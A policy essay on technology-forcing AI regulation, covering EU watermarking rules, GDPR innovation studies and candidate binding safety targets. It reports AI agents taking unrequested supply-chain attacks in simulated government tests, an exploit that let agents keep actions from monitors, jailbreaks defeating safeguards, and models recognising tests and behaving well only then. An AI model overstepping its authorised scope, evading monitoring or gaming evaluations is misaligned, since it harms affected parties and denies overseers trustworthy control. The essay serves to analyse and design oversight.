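The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply, an extension that the EU adopted in June, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, reports that violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

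The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply. For most content it calls for two layers of marking. The first is metadata, a note attached to the file saying that AI generated or altered the content. The company signs the note cryptographically, which reveals any tampering. But a screenshot copies a picture without its metadata, so the second layer is an invisible watermark in the content itself. A company can add the watermark while generating the content or afterward.

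### What a watermark can do

Plain text can't carry metadata, so marking it depends on the watermark alone. In a hypothetical scheme, a text generator favours a secret half of its vocabulary, so that 60% of its tokens (words or parts of words) come from that half, compared with about 50% in ordinary writing. A detector that has been given the secret half counts the favoured tokens and calculates how likely ordinary writing is to contain so many by chance.

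| Length of text | Favoured tokens, ordinary writing | Favoured tokens, watermarked | Chance that ordinary writing scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | About 50 | About 60 | 3% |
| 200 tokens | About 100 | About 120 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | About 500 | About 600 | Less than one in a billion |

Short texts therefore give the detector little evidence. Rewriting also weakens the watermark. If someone replaces half the tokens in the 200-token text, the share of favoured tokens drops to about 55%, and ordinary writing reaches that share about 9% of the time. A teacher who used such a detector on student essays would accuse many innocent students.

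The code requires watermarks in plain text of more than 200 tokens but accepts that they may be unreliable. Companies may therefore let only verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, use the text detector. The code's drafters acknowledge that for other content, usually no single technique meets all four requirements. They considered forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked content, too immature to meet them.

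A missing mark also proves little, because someone may have removed it or used a system that never added one.

The code requires companies to test whether their marks survive compression, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks, and to demonstrate low error rates, but it sets no numerical threshold for either. Companies can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Carmakers under the 1970 Clean Air Act, by contrast, had to meet exact emission limits in grams per mile.

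### Does the marking duty force better watermarks?

The strictness of the duty depends on how "technically feasible" is defined. The law firm Covington reports that in draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission defined feasible solutions as those companies can implement with currently available technology and methods. Feasibility didn't depend on a company's resources, so a small firm couldn't cite a lack of money as a reason not to comply. On that reading, Article 50(2) is a technology-based standard, because the best available technique determines what everyone has to do.

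The duty extends only to what is feasible, so no company breaks the law if nobody invents a better watermark. In the 1970s a carmaker without a working device needed a suspension to avoid penalties, but an AI company without a robust text watermark needs no such relief. A company that does invent one may face the ratchet effect, because its invention raises the state of the art. The code encourages signatories to invest in better techniques, but this measure is optional.

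Outside suppliers have more to gain from a better product, as they did with scrubbers. The code allows AI companies to use other firms' marking and detection tools, and the suppliers of those tools can also sign it.

The code's interoperability requirement does the most to force new technology. When the Commission published the code in June 2026, no common standard existed for detecting different companies' watermarks, so someone checking a picture might have to try one detector after another. Signatories accepted a deadline of 2 February 2027 to put in place a solution that didn't yet exist. They can build a common way of sending queries to the right detector, add a public signpost to the content, run a shared detector, or find something comparable. But the difficulty is mainly getting rivals to cooperate, as it was with catalytic converters and lead-free petrol, and the requirement again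 applies only as far as is technically feasible.

The code could also favour today's techniques. A company may replace the two layers with something else, but it has to prove to the authorities that the alternative is at least as good. Using the two layers is safer, especially since the European Commission says enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Commission. A review at least every two years reduces the risk that the code will still favour the two layers after better methods appear.

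It's too early to know whether the duty has led to any inventions. The code's drafters describe several marking techniques as readily available, so the duty's first effect will probably be that more companies use them.

### Did data protection law reduce innovation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the most debated of the older digital rules, has governed how organisations handle personal data in the EU since May 2018.

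*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper by Tomić and Dragičević (2026), compared growth in patenting around the GDPR, the European Green Deal (a climate programme announced in 2019) and the AI Act. It used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, from which they selected about 120,000 patents on computer security and cryptography to represent privacy technology, 938,000 on climate technology and 102,000 on core AI.

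Companies file some patents for tactical reasons, so the researchers repeated the comparison for what they call "high quality" patents, those with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three.

| Growth in patents | EU | United States | Rest of the world | EU, "high quality" | US, "high quality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, after the GDPR | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
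| Climate technology, after the Green Deal | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Core AI, after the AI Act proposal | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

Tomić and Dragičević conclude that none of the three packages suppressed innovation, since EU patenting never fell. But patenting was growing everywhere, so a law could have slowed that growth considerably without causing a fall. They also write that the EU didn't lag behind other comparators, but their table shows patenting growing faster in the rest of the world than in the EU in all three fields.

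The AI comparison can't show what the AI Act did, because the EU didn't adopt the Act until 2024. The comparison starts from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and sets the average for 2016–2020 against the single year 2021. The climate result is also hard to interpret, because the EU subsidised green technology at the same time. Tomić and Dragičević couldn't separate the effects of the two policies because the policies moved together so closely.

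The GDPR is a better test because it came without a matching subsidy programme. But comparing European and American patenting before and after the law assumes that the two would have kept pace without it, and the study's own checks raise doubts about that. The study also compared the EU with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path before 2018. On this measure, privacy technology's share of patents was 4.6 percentage points lower than expected. When the study ran the same test on eleven other economies, as if each had been regulated, two showed a larger shortfall, so the result could easily be chance.

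The GDPR result reverses when only "high quality" patents are counted, but the filter used to select them measures international collaboration. A team from Paris, Milan and Munich passes it, while a team from three American states doesn't. Growth on this measure may partly reflect more collaboration within Europe.

Encryption patents are also weak evidence about companies that use personal data. The GDPR could increase demand for security software while making it harder to start an advertising or app business, and such a business may file few patents. Meyers and de Streel write that the thriving European privacy technology sector lawmakers hoped for has not emerged. They also cite work by Blind, Niebel and Rammer suggesting that the GDPR shifted companies from radical innovation towards incremental improvements. If so, a simple count of patents could miss the loss of radical innovation.

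Commercial success has followed a prescriptive digital rule, however. Meyers and de Streel write that the EU mandated the GSM standard for mobile phones, while the United States let several standards compete. Nokia and Ericsson then became world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s. But European companies had already developed GSM during the 1980s, so the mandate created a large market for an existing technology and didn't force a new one.

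### Is regulation the reason Europe lags behind?

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness names regulatory burden as one of the main causes of the EU's weak performance. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in the same year that the choice between digital regulation and innovation is a false one. Tomić and Dragičević agree with Bradford. They attribute the gap between European and American research spending to differences in capital markets, industry and public research funding, and estimate that regulation accounts for only about 2% of it.

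That figure is weaker support than it looks because it relies on a general index of product market regulation, which can't isolate the effect of data protection or AI rules. The data cover 33 countries between 2005 and 2023. The shares assigned to the different causes also add up to about 155%, which the paper attributes to overlap between them.

Bradford may still be right that Europe would lag without its digital rules. Fragmented capital markets could plausibly hold back a young company that needs money to grow, whatever the privacy rules are. But Bradford's claim is about a whole economy, and it could be true even if the GDPR stopped some products from reaching the market. It also doesn't show that a digital rule has made any company invent something it otherwise wouldn't have.

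## What could a binding AI safety target measure?

An inspector in 1975 could measure any car's emissions in grams per mile. Carmakers and regulators agreed on what the number meant, repeat tests gave roughly the same result, and the test measured the gases that polluted the air. The result was also fairly hard to fake, though Volkswagen later did so with a defeat device. A regulator who wanted to force AI safety technology in the same way would need a measure with these properties.

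### Resistance to misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block harmful answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how hard these safeguards are to defeat. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI said it had found one for every system it tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

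A regulator could turn this into a target by requiring a model to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack. If the number were high enough, developers would have to invent better safeguards.

But hours of expert work are a much less stable unit than grams. The number of hours depends on who the experts are and what tools they have, and it can drop suddenly when somebody publishes a new technique. Developers can also patch the jailbreaks that testers report without making the model much harder to attack in other ways. A model that refused every question about biology would pass, so the rule would also have to limit how often a model refuses harmless requests.

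Forbidden answers are also only loosely linked to real harm. Whether such an answer helps someone build a weapon depends on their skill and equipment, and on what they could have learned elsewhere.

### Actions outside the authorised scope

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, sometimes take actions that nobody authorized. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports AISI's results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were out of scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs.

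Rates this high are easy to measure. If testers ran each model, say, 100 times, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 21–39% and 3–13%, so chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Testers can also reset and rerun a simulation, and specify in advance what the agent may do. In ordinary work, what an agent may do is less clear. If a user asks an agent to repair a program and the repair requires changing another team's code, reasonable people may disagree about whether the agent had permission.

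A count of completed attacks also mixes inclination with skill, because a model that tries and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. A regulator should therefore count attempts too.

The link to harm is closer here than for jailbreaks, because agents have overstepped outside simulations. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's filters against hacking, so the 29.2% figure doesn't predict what customers' agents would do.

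OpenAI already uses measures of this kind to decide on releases. It dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on deception and "scope authorization", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But OpenAI chose both the tests and the pass mark, and a binding target would need someone else to set them in advance.

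### Whether people can monitor the model

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that plans to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes that plan in its reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared capability thresholds for the industry, with monitorability as the main condition for passing the first, but gave no number.

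Researchers could score a monitor by collecting cases in which they know a model misbehaved and counting how many the monitor flags at a fixed rate of false alarms. Other laboratories could repeat the test on the same cases. But the score would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers had thought to include. A monitor could also score well and still miss actions that never reach it. In October 2026 the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported an exploit at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

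Pressure to raise the score could also make monitoring worse. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to misbehave without revealing it in its reasoning. OpenAI's training guidance of September 2026 therefore recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. A binding monitorability target would tempt companies to ignore this advice.

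A rule written around chains of thought might also freeze technology, by favouring models that reason in text even after someone finds a better way to inspect models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a more open target. Developers would agree not to pass a capability limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. This is close to technology forcing because the successor doesn't exist yet, but Pachocki describes an industry standard, not a law.

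### When the requirement would start to apply

Pachocki's proposal also needs a measure of capability, to determine when a model has reached the limit. He suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it wasn't trained on:

log-perplexity = −(sum of the logs of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens) ÷ number of tokens

A lower value means better predictions. The last column of the table converts OpenAI's figures into the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token, assuming they use natural logarithms.

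| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's values because the company calculated them on its own internal code, as the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. Pachocki acknowledges that other companies use different test data. He also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company close to the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and gain capability in other ways.

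Perplexity may still be better than a limit on computing power. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that it is, because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. But neither shows whether a model is safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposes no values himself.

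### A ceiling on catastrophic risk

A regulator could also limit the chance of disaster directly. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set an acceptable level for each kind of risk and that developers show their risk is below it. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They borrow the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where reactor designs must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

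The reactor limit specifies a period, while the AI examples don't. If the 1 in 100,000 figure applied to each model each year, the total risk from 20 models over ten years could reach 1 in 500.

A target must also define the size of the harm. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that does this, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and could cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As Baker Botts describes it, the draft gives no probability. A regulator would need something more precise than Amodei's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the right choices can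 make AI's risks "very small".

Even with a complete definition, nobody could measure the risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI model has no comparable parts. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed caused harm on this scale, so there is no accident record to work from either. A ceiling on catastrophic risk is the target most closely linked to harm, but it is also the easiest to game, because a company can choose favourable assumptions.

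### How many clean tests would be enough?

A single emissions test is informative because a car emits something on every mile, but a dangerous AI failure might happen once in a million tasks, so most tests would miss it.

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

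(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For small *p* this gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in *n* trials therefore means the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. The last column of the table assumes customers give the model 10 million tasks a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Failures per day at that rate |
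|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 10 |

Asking a model three million short questions is affordable. If each trial were an agent working on a task that cost $5 in computing, the tests would cost $15 million, which a large developer could also pay. Generalizing from the results is harder, because three million runs of one scenario reveal little about scenarios unlike it. An average failure rate is also the wrong measure of protection against attackers, because they look for the conditions in which a model fails.

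No number of trials can show that the rate is exactly zero, which is a difficulty for "red lines" that no system may ever cross, such as those the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes. Researchers also disagree about such limits for other reasons. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) were split on regulatory red lines, although almost all favoured transparency measures. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the split may not reflect the field.

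### When the model recognises the test

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in real use. Wasil and colleagues cited evidence of this in 2024, and Pachocki expects such awareness to increase. A model can pick up this behaviour in training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software deliberately.

The calculation above is unreliable if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes three million trials, but in 90% of them it detects the test and behaves well for that reason. Only the other 300,000 trials are evidence about real use, so the bound is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million. If the model detected every test, even a billion clean trials would not show how it behaves in real use.

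OpenAI's September guidance recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting "blocking thresholds" for that rate. A binding rule could include such a threshold, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

After carmakers gamed emissions tests, the European Union introduced tests on public roads. The closest equivalent for AI is to check samples of real use. This works for frequent, minor failures, but a regulator can't wait for a catastrophe to find out that a model can cause one.

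### Arguing that a system is safe

A regulator could instead require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

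For example, a developer might claim that a training run won't lead to an attack on outside computers. It could support this with three smaller claims: that the model rarely attempts such attacks, that its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) would contain an attempt, and that monitors would catch any that escaped it. OpenAI's guidance relies on the same three protections, which it calls alignment training, containment and monitoring.

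Splitting the claim makes low rates much easier to support. If each protection fails at most once in 100 times and the failures are independent, all three fail together at most once in a million. About 400 clean trials of each would be enough for 95% confidence in all three limits at once, so 1,200 trials could replace three million. But the failures may well not be independent, because a model skilled enough to break out of its sandbox may also be skilled enough to disable the monitor. No simple count of trials can settle whether the failures are independent, so someone has to judge the argument that they are.

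Wasil and colleagues would accept test results as well as evidence about a model's internal workings, its training and the company's practices, such as information security and emergency planning. One of their suggestions could become a technology-forcing target. Testers would prepare, say, 100 models that give identical outputs on a set of questions, but they would train some of them to disregard instructions when they infer that nobody is monitoring them. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone.

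The score would be a simple percentage, testers could repeat the exercise with new models, and developers couldn't prepare for a set they hadn't seen. The main weakness is how well the score would track harm, because deception that testers build into a model may look different from deception that develops by itself. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues wrote that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

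In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each level of capability brings new complexity. The guidance covers only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and not the use of the finished model. By November OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

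### Who judges the argument?

Under OpenAI's guidance, several senior managers review each safety case, and any one can veto the training run. They include the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

A veto for the head of safety is a check, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks and lets the company's leadership reject the advice of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. Outsiders have found problems that internal review missed or left open. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. When OpenAI said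 it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

An outside judge would need a standard for good evidence. OpenAI argued in September that common standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

The law must also specify who has to prove what. Wasil and colleagues want the developer to prove that a model is safe enough. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. When nobody can measure the risk well, the side with the burden of proof will often lose. This happened to the EPA in 1973, after a court made it defend its forecast that catalytic converters would be ready.

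### How specific should the law be?

Congress could write a limit of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile into a statute because engineers already knew how to measure hydrocarbons. For AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that policymakers instead start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, while governments urgently built up expertise. The requirements would then probably become more specific over time.

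They reason that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can more easily judge whether a company's practices are adequate than write detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so they want close oversight. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more detailed rules.

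They warn that specific rules become outdated and encourage box-ticking. This applies most clearly to rules that prescribe a technique, such as a requirement to train models with human feedback, which is one of their examples. A limit on unauthorised actions can be just as specific without prescribing a technique. However, the test used to check compliance would still become outdated as models learned to recognise it or became too capable for it.

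A rule could therefore be divided between a law, a regulator's decisions and technical standards. The law could state the duty, assign the burden of proof and give the regulator power to block a model. The regulator could set the limits and deadlines, and technical standards could describe the tests, since experts can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. If the regulator never sets a limit, developers have only an open-ended duty like the one in the EU's AI Act.

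In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should adopt rough practices early and keep revising them, because a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades. Such revision suits the tests better than the limits, which companies have an incentive to loosen.

Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be specific from the start. A limit on unauthorised actions in simulation is a good candidate, because testers can already measure how often these actions occur and the best models still have room to improve. For catastrophic risk, a regulator would have to rely on a safety case and its reviewers' judgement.

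## Would a forcing target work on frontier AI developers?

A regulator could already measure some kinds of unsafe behaviour well enough to set a limit. For the limit to work, developers would have to respond by making their models safer, instead of gaming the test or lobbying for relief. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expects strict rules to produce research. The main reasons for doubt are that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, that few companies could do the work, and that some of their rivals are abroad.

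### Russell's proposal

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He thought "safe" was too vague for a legal requirement, so he proposed first requiring developers to prove that a system won't do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or revealing classified information. A company would have to withdraw any system that did one of these things, and might also pay a fine.

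This is technology forcing, because no developer could supply such a proof. Russell calls large language models black boxes whose inner workings are largely impossible to understand. He expects more research on making AI predictable and controllable to be an important "side-effect" of the rule.

Russell has since put numbers on the risk in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, they should accept at most a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That implies a current risk of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, which nobody has measured. His meltdown figure is also 1,000 times stricter than the reactor design limit that Wasil and colleagues cite. The numbers show how strict Russell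 wants the rule to be, but a regulator couldn't test a model against them.

In September 2026 he rejected merely slowing AI down, comparing it to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants "a barrier across the track" that a company can pass only by demonstrating the necessary safety properties, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at the company has also called for such regulation.

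A barrier gives a company a strong reason to do the research, because it can't sell the new model otherwise. But the more that model is worth, the more the company will also spend on lobbying to lower the barrier.

### Do safety rules slow AI down?

Opponents of safety rules often argue that a country that adopts them will lose its lead to a rival. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that such leads are too short to be worth the danger. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that rules don't slow innovation much, and that environmental regulation is perhaps the strongest evidence of this.

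That evidence is weaker than he suggests. He relies on the strong Porter hypothesis, the version with the least statistical support. He writes that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. This appears to be the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered only green innovation and found varied results. He also says that Tesla emerged directly from California's electric-car mandate, but its founders started the company while California was weakening the mandate.

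His evidence from finance has a different problem. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision, in a "regulatory sandbox", later attracted far more investment than other firms. But promising firms are more likely to enter and complete a sandbox, and a sandbox helps firms comply with existing rules instead of setting a target they can't yet meet.

Abiri's most relevant example is the American export controls that limited the chips Chinese AI developers could buy. The developers responded by finding ways to get comparable results with far less computing power, so a binding constraint can lead to innovation in this industry. However, efficiency also makes a model cheaper to run, which gives developers a commercial reason to pursue it. They may work less hard on a safety property that customers never notice.

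Abiri doesn't need the strong version of the hypothesis anyway, since a safety rule can be worth its cost if it prevents enough harm.

### What if nobody knows how to meet the target?

When Congress set the 1970 emission limits, engineers had known for 13 years that a catalyst could clean exhaust. AI developers have no equivalent for proving safety, so in this respect Russell's proof of safety looks more like cellulosic fuel than the catalytic converter. Hadfield (2026) writes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that there is no established science for evaluating an AI system's risks or reliably reducing them. A drug company knows which risks to look for and how to run a trial, but red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is still largely improvised.

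Companies say that governments shouldn't set a limit on risk because the companies don't know how to comply with one. Russell replied that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power", according to *stuart russell iaseai ama*, an online summary of a question-and-answer session. The comparison gives a good reason to keep a dangerous system off the market, but it doesn't show that research into how to comply would succeed. If the research failed, the rule would act as a ban on new models without forcing any technology, though Russell might accept that outcome.

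Narrower targets are more promising. For example, safeguards against biological misuse have become much harder to defeat, so developers evidently know some ways to improve them.

Enforcement would also be less disruptive than it was for cars, which would make the threat of it more believable. In 1973 the EPA feared that requiring converters everywhere would disrupt the economy. A government could block a new AI model without closing the company, because the developer could go on selling its older models, as OpenAI could when it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

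OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer will give up a release because of safety tests. But OpenAI chose the tests and could have ignored the result, so the decision doesn't show that a legal target would induce innovation. A later model that passed the same tests because of a new safety technique would be better evidence.

OpenAI's pause in training is closer to forcing. In September 2026 the company stopped training its most capable models, and it resumed after what The Straits Times described as a security overhaul. Training had to wait for better safeguards, but OpenAI itself decided when they were good enough.

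Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it because it could carry out cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. A couple of weeks is enough time to negotiate or adjust existing safeguards, but hardly enough to invent new ones.

### Few developers and few suppliers

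*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. A small group can more easily hold back together so that the government concludes a target is impossible, but doing so would still be risky. With the costs in the earlier example of two carmakers, each of five firms would have to be about 97% sure that each rival would hold back before holding back itself paid off. A developer that met the target alone could also sell new models while its rivals couldn't.

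That reward shrinks if rivals can copy the safety technique, as Puller's model predicts. The public gains when developers share their safety methods, but sharing reduces each developer's reason to find them.

Developers may also coordinate openly. Gilman writes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did. Such an agreement could make AI safer, but regular talks about what is achievable could also help companies oppose a strict target together.

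AI has no clear counterpart to Engelhard, the outside supplier that showed the EPA a working converter. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research mostly test models, which can show that a model misses the target but not that a better one was possible. The nearest substitute for Engelhard would be a rival developer whose model passes, as Honda's engine did in 1972. More suppliers might appear once a rule created a market, as most scrubber makers did. But they would need developers' cooperation for any safeguard that has to be built into a model during training, and airbag makers had the same problem with carmakers.

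### Rivals abroad

The emission limits applied to every new car sold in the United States, so foreign carmakers had to meet them too. Hadfield proposes a way to give a government similar control over AI. Developers would register their most advanced models, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered one. The government could then halt a model by suspending its registration.

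This would protect a country's market better than its safety. A foreign criminal can attack an American hospital with a model that nobody in America has bought. Models are even harder to control when their weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) are public. Russell wanted every copy to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But the same statement says that removing safety restrictions from such models is "trivially easy", and a determined user might remove the shutdown code too.

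Abiri's point about short leads is also an argument against a purely national target. If foreign developers catch up within months, a dangerous capability that one country blocks may soon be available from another. That strengthens the case for an international agreement, and Russell cites the CFC treaty as a precedent. CFCs were easier to control by treaty, because a few companies made them and chemists already knew the likely substitutes.

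China does regulate AI, which weakens the claim that its companies would race ahead unhindered. Abiri reports that Baidu had to wait about six months to release its chatbot ERNIE Bot while regulators assessed it. Rules can therefore cause long delays, but later Chinese models mostly passed the assessment within weeks, once companies had standard documents to submit.

### When the technology changes faster than the rule

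California's bill SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how quickly that threshold began to look outdated. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on reasoning. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly fell below the threshold.

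This problem comes from how the bill decided which models to cover. A limit on unauthorised actions would apply equally whether a model gained its abilities from more training or from longer reasoning. Fast development also helps forcing. Carmakers take years to redesign an engine, while leading AI developers release new models months apart, so a regulator could set shorter deadlines and learn sooner whether a limit was too strict.

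A forcing target needs to apply whether or not the developer has found a problem. Regulating any model with dangerous properties could keep the coverage current, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

### Harm that can't be undone

Volkswagen sold cars that met the emission limit only in the laboratory, and regulators could improve the tests after they found out. An AI system that behaved well only during tests might cause a disaster before anyone discovered the deception. Russell's requirement of approval before release would let regulators act before harm occurred, but only if approval rested on evidence that the model couldn't manipulate.

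Approval before release may also come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, and that a company can cause harm by using a model internally. A target for catastrophic risk would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as sales.

It would also need a different safety valve from the one for cars. When converters weren't ready, the EPA temporarily allowed dirtier cars. If a safeguard against catastrophe isn't ready, a temporary exemption exposes people to the danger the rule is meant to prevent. It would be safer to postpone the new model, and to extend deadlines only for less serious risks.

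### How a weak rule can backfire

A badly placed rule can reduce safety even when regulators can measure it perfectly. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this in a model with two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The moves come in this order:

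1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the system to a chosen safety level.
4. The specialist improves it further and sells it.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety:

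developer's profit = *s* × *r* × final safety − *c* × (developer's safety level)²

specialist's profit = (1 − *s*) × *r* × final safety − *d* × (safety added by the specialist)²

Here *s* is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c* and *d* set the two companies' costs. The squares mean that each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. The table gives the results when *r*, *c* and *d* all equal 1 and the companies divide revenue evenly.

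| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
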